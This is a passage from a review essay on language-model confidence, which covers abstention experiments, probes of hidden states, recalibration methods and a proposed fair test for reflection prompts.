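In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 57% of questions. Its confidence from the first phase was about ten times as strong a predictor of abstention as question difficulty. In the third phase, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without intervention, 66.5% when the researchers pushed its states towards low confidence, and 7.0% when they pushed them towards high confidence. In the fourth phase, higher thresholds led to more abstention. Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models tested, although it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the answer's probability did.

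Kumaran and colleagues estimate that two thirds of the effect in the third phase worked through confidence, which they measured as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the abstain option's. But Gemma abstains when the abstain option has the highest probability, so this measure is almost the same as the decision itself, which slightly weakens the causal claim. The experiment shows that a direction in Gemma's hidden states controls abstention, but it is less certain that this direction represents an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

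The results do not conflict with Moran and Whiting's, because a model's confidence can guide its behaviour without reflecting anything particular to that model. Suppose two students both skip questions on obscure topics because they have little confidence in their answers. Each would choose which questions to skip just as well using the other's confidence ratings.

Confidence can also guide behaviour without being very accurate. Gemma answered 33.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and got 59.2% of those right. Under the strongest push towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. This implies that it got about half of the extra questions right, so the questions it had skipped were not much harder for it. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's abstention does not depend on special access to whether its answers are correct.

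GPT-4o also made poor use of its information when choosing which questions to skip. It skipped more than half of them, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer every question. On a separate set of questions, the probability of its chosen option distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. Skipping the same share of questions, starting with those where this probability was lowest, should have left about nine in ten of the remaining answers right. The prompt may partly explain the poor result, because it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

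### Predictions that contain an attempt

MATH was the exception in Moran and Whiting's results because reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, often solved it first and then reported how it had gone instead of predicting. Confidence tracked relative ability mainly when a reasoning model was paired with one that does not reason at length (median tau 0.129). In other pairs, the relationship was not statistically reliable.

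*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) avoided this problem by testing only models that did not reason before predicting. All of them overestimated how many of 1,140 short programming tasks they would solve.

Moran and Whiting regard solving the problem first as a way to bypass self-knowledge. But people's most accurate judgements of learning depend on something similar, a silent attempt to recall the answer. By that standard, a reasoning model that tries the problem before rating itself is using the human strategy without being prompted. This affects the proposal to ask for one rating before a task and another after it, because a reasoning model's first rating may take as much computation as an answer and contain much the same information as the second.

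### Bringing the information into the rating

A model simply asked for its confidence already draws on some evaluation of its answer. In the earlier study of Gemma's stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues found that the assessment stored just after the answer explained much of the variation in ratings that token probabilities left unexplained. Merely rewording the request will probably retrieve the same assessment, so a useful prompt has to make the model work out something new.

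Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models hold more information about their accuracy than they report. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe's predictions from the hidden states had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of repeated attempts that were right. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions in the hidden states, which suggests that the model did not use the first signal when it produced its rating. However, perpendicular probes can still give correlated predictions if the features they use tend to occur together.

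The alignment between the directions for confidence and accuracy also depended on what the model was asked to do. When it rated its chances without solving the problem, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and gave a rating in the same reply, they were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar recommend asking for the solution and the rating separately. This advice may not apply to reasoning models, which Yoon and colleagues found gave better ratings after working through a question in the same reply.

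Moran and Whiting provide some evidence that written reflection contains information the final judgement leaves out. They fitted a simple classifier to features of the question and of the text a model wrote while deciding whether it could answer, such as the text's length and how often the model hedged or corrected itself. On legal questions, Gemini Flash's own judgements had an AUROC of 0.474, worse than guessing, while the classifier reached 0.788. The classifier beat the model's judgements on three of the six benchmarks. But it reached 0.662 on the legal questions using only their wording, and it was trained on graded answers, so only part of the gain came from the reflection.

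### What training teaches

Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. On questions from topics left out of the training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards.

These two figures were measured differently. Before training, each model stated its confidence as a number. Afterwards, the researchers read the confidence from a probe, which they had trained together with changes to the model's parameters. They did not fit a probe to the untrained models, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the new way of reading confidence. The changed models could no longer answer questions, so the result was a separate predictor built from the model rather than a model that rates itself better in conversation.

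The trained confidence followed two signals. On questions close to the training data, it followed accuracy. On more distant ones, it followed output consistency, or how strongly the model favoured a single option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options, a measure of how spread out they are, and M is the number of options. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is 0.01. On medical questions, one Qwen model's confidence correlated with consistency at 0.94 and with accuracy at 0.81. On arithmetic, where the test questions were very similar to the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.99.

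The models learned to follow consistency early in training, and this skill carried over to other subjects. They learned to follow accuracy later, and that skill did not carry over. Yax and colleagues compare the second skill to an outside observer's knowledge of how well someone does on familiar topics. If only the first skill carries over, even training cannot teach a model to notice errors it makes consistently on unfamiliar subjects, and a reflection prompt is unlikely to do better.

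Models can also be trained to state their confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained Gemma 3 4B to give a confidence rating based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. The first attempt failed because a filter had removed almost all the low-confidence training examples. Without the filter, the stated rating separated right answers from wrong ones better than a score computed from token probabilities. But the model gave only two ratings, 5% and 95%, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell by 7.5 points.

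### Useful without introspection

A prompt can be useful without giving a model access to its own workings. The coding agent found the missing field in the library catalogue by reading the code. Kaddour and colleagues had deliberately used a separate agent for the review, and its evidence would have been just as good coming from another company's model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take the same practical view when they treat ratings as signals that may or may not predict failure.

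This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses such prompts on the grounds that models cannot introspect. It also makes the human evidence less relevant. If a prompt works by making a model check its answer against the code or consider rival answers, the evidence for it has to come from tests of that prompt, not from what helps students remember word pairs. And if the prompt doesn't rely on self-knowledge, there is no reason to have the model rate its own work when a better model is available.

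### Whether cheaper methods do as well

The main alternatives to a reflection prompt have different costs.

| Method | Graded answers needed | Extra cost per question | Can change which answers rank lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection prompt | None | A longer reply | Yes |
| Recalibration | Some | Almost none | Hardly |
| Agreement among samples | None | Several more answers | Yes |
| Training | Often thousands | Little or none | Yes |

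Recalibration is very hard to beat when calibration is the only goal. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports tests in which researchers fitted formulas to half of a model's stated ratings and applied them to the other half. Platt scaling, the S-shaped curve described earlier, reduced ECE from 0.568 to 0.008 for a small Llama model on one set of factual questions, and to between 0.016 and 0.036 in three other comparisons. Few of the prompts in earlier sections reached an ECE that low. However, another common formula raised ECE from 0.176 to 0.232 in one of these comparisons.

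Platt scaling almost never improves discrimination. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the fitted curve rose throughout in all 22 combinations of model and task, so the ranking of answers did not change. Reflection prompts could therefore be useful only for improving the ranking, or for improving calibration where no graded answers to similar questions exist.

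Agreement among samples can improve the ranking, but it misses errors that a model repeats. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that sampling methods were better calibrated than stated ratings but took more computation. No prompting strategy consistently improved calibration except versions of top-k, which asks for several guesses with probabilities.

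Training does well on both measures when there are enough graded answers. Xiao and colleagues compared several ways of predicting whether Llama 3.1 8B had answered a question correctly.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted rating from Qwen3 32B | 0.161 | 0.833 |
| The same, with five similar graded examples in the prompt | 0.103 | 0.862 |
| A small model trained on Llama's past answers | 0.017 | 0.857 |
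| A small model trained on the past answers of eight models | 0.023 | 0.890 |

The last row used the records of other models as well as Llama's own and had the best AUROC. This again suggests that much of what predicts success is common to many models. The second row shows that a prompt can provide some of the benefit if it includes graded examples, but a smaller model gained nothing from them.

The methods can also work together. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averaged a model's stated confidence over the sampled answers that agreed with one another. First training the model to state better-calibrated confidence reduced the expected calibration error of this average from 0.176 to 0.097 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.305 to 0.182 on unfamiliar ones.

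### A fair test

To test a reflection prompt fairly, a researcher would have the model answer every question once, then grade and keep those answers. The researcher would then ask the model to rate the same answers in every condition, wording the request identically so that only the text before it differs. Even the spelling of each answer should stay the same, because average confidence rose by 11 points when Kim and Kang replaced one accepted form of a correct answer with another.

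The reflection prompt then needs several rivals, each of which tests a different explanation for its success.

| Rival | Conclusion if it does as well as reflection |
|---|---|
| A plain rating, recalibrated | The prompt only moved the ratings up or down |
| Unrelated filler text of the same length | Any extra text has the same effect |
| A free review of the same length | The fixed steps are unnecessary |
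| A second model that rates the same answer | The benefit does not depend on self-knowledge |
| The length of the answer | The rating adds nothing to an obvious clue |

*Pinocchio* (2026), which proposes a fast way to estimate a model's uncertainty, uses three of these alternatives: recalibrated ratings, answer length and a second model. It fits the formulas on half of the answers and tests them on the rest. A test of reflection should do the same. It should also recalibrate the reflective ratings, because recalibrating only the plain ones would give them an unfair advantage.

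Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. A second model rating the first model's answer always gets it as someone else's, so both models should receive the answer in the user's message. It would also help to show the second model the first one's written reflection. If the second model's ratings then improve as much as the first model's did, the useful information is in the text of the reflection.

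When a strategy hides the answer or asks for a prediction, the rating does not concern one particular answer, so it should be compared with the share of repeated attempts that succeed. For reasoning models, the researcher should also check whether the model already worked out a solution while making the prediction.

Studies need to report calibration and discrimination separately, preferably within each task, so that a model doesn't score well just by giving lower confidence on mathematics than on trivia. Kim and Kang recommend reporting AUROC alongside ECE, with intervals for the difference between methods. The test also has to be large, because with 1,000 questions, half of them answered correctly, an AUROC near 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.03, as large as some of the gains reported for reflection prompts.
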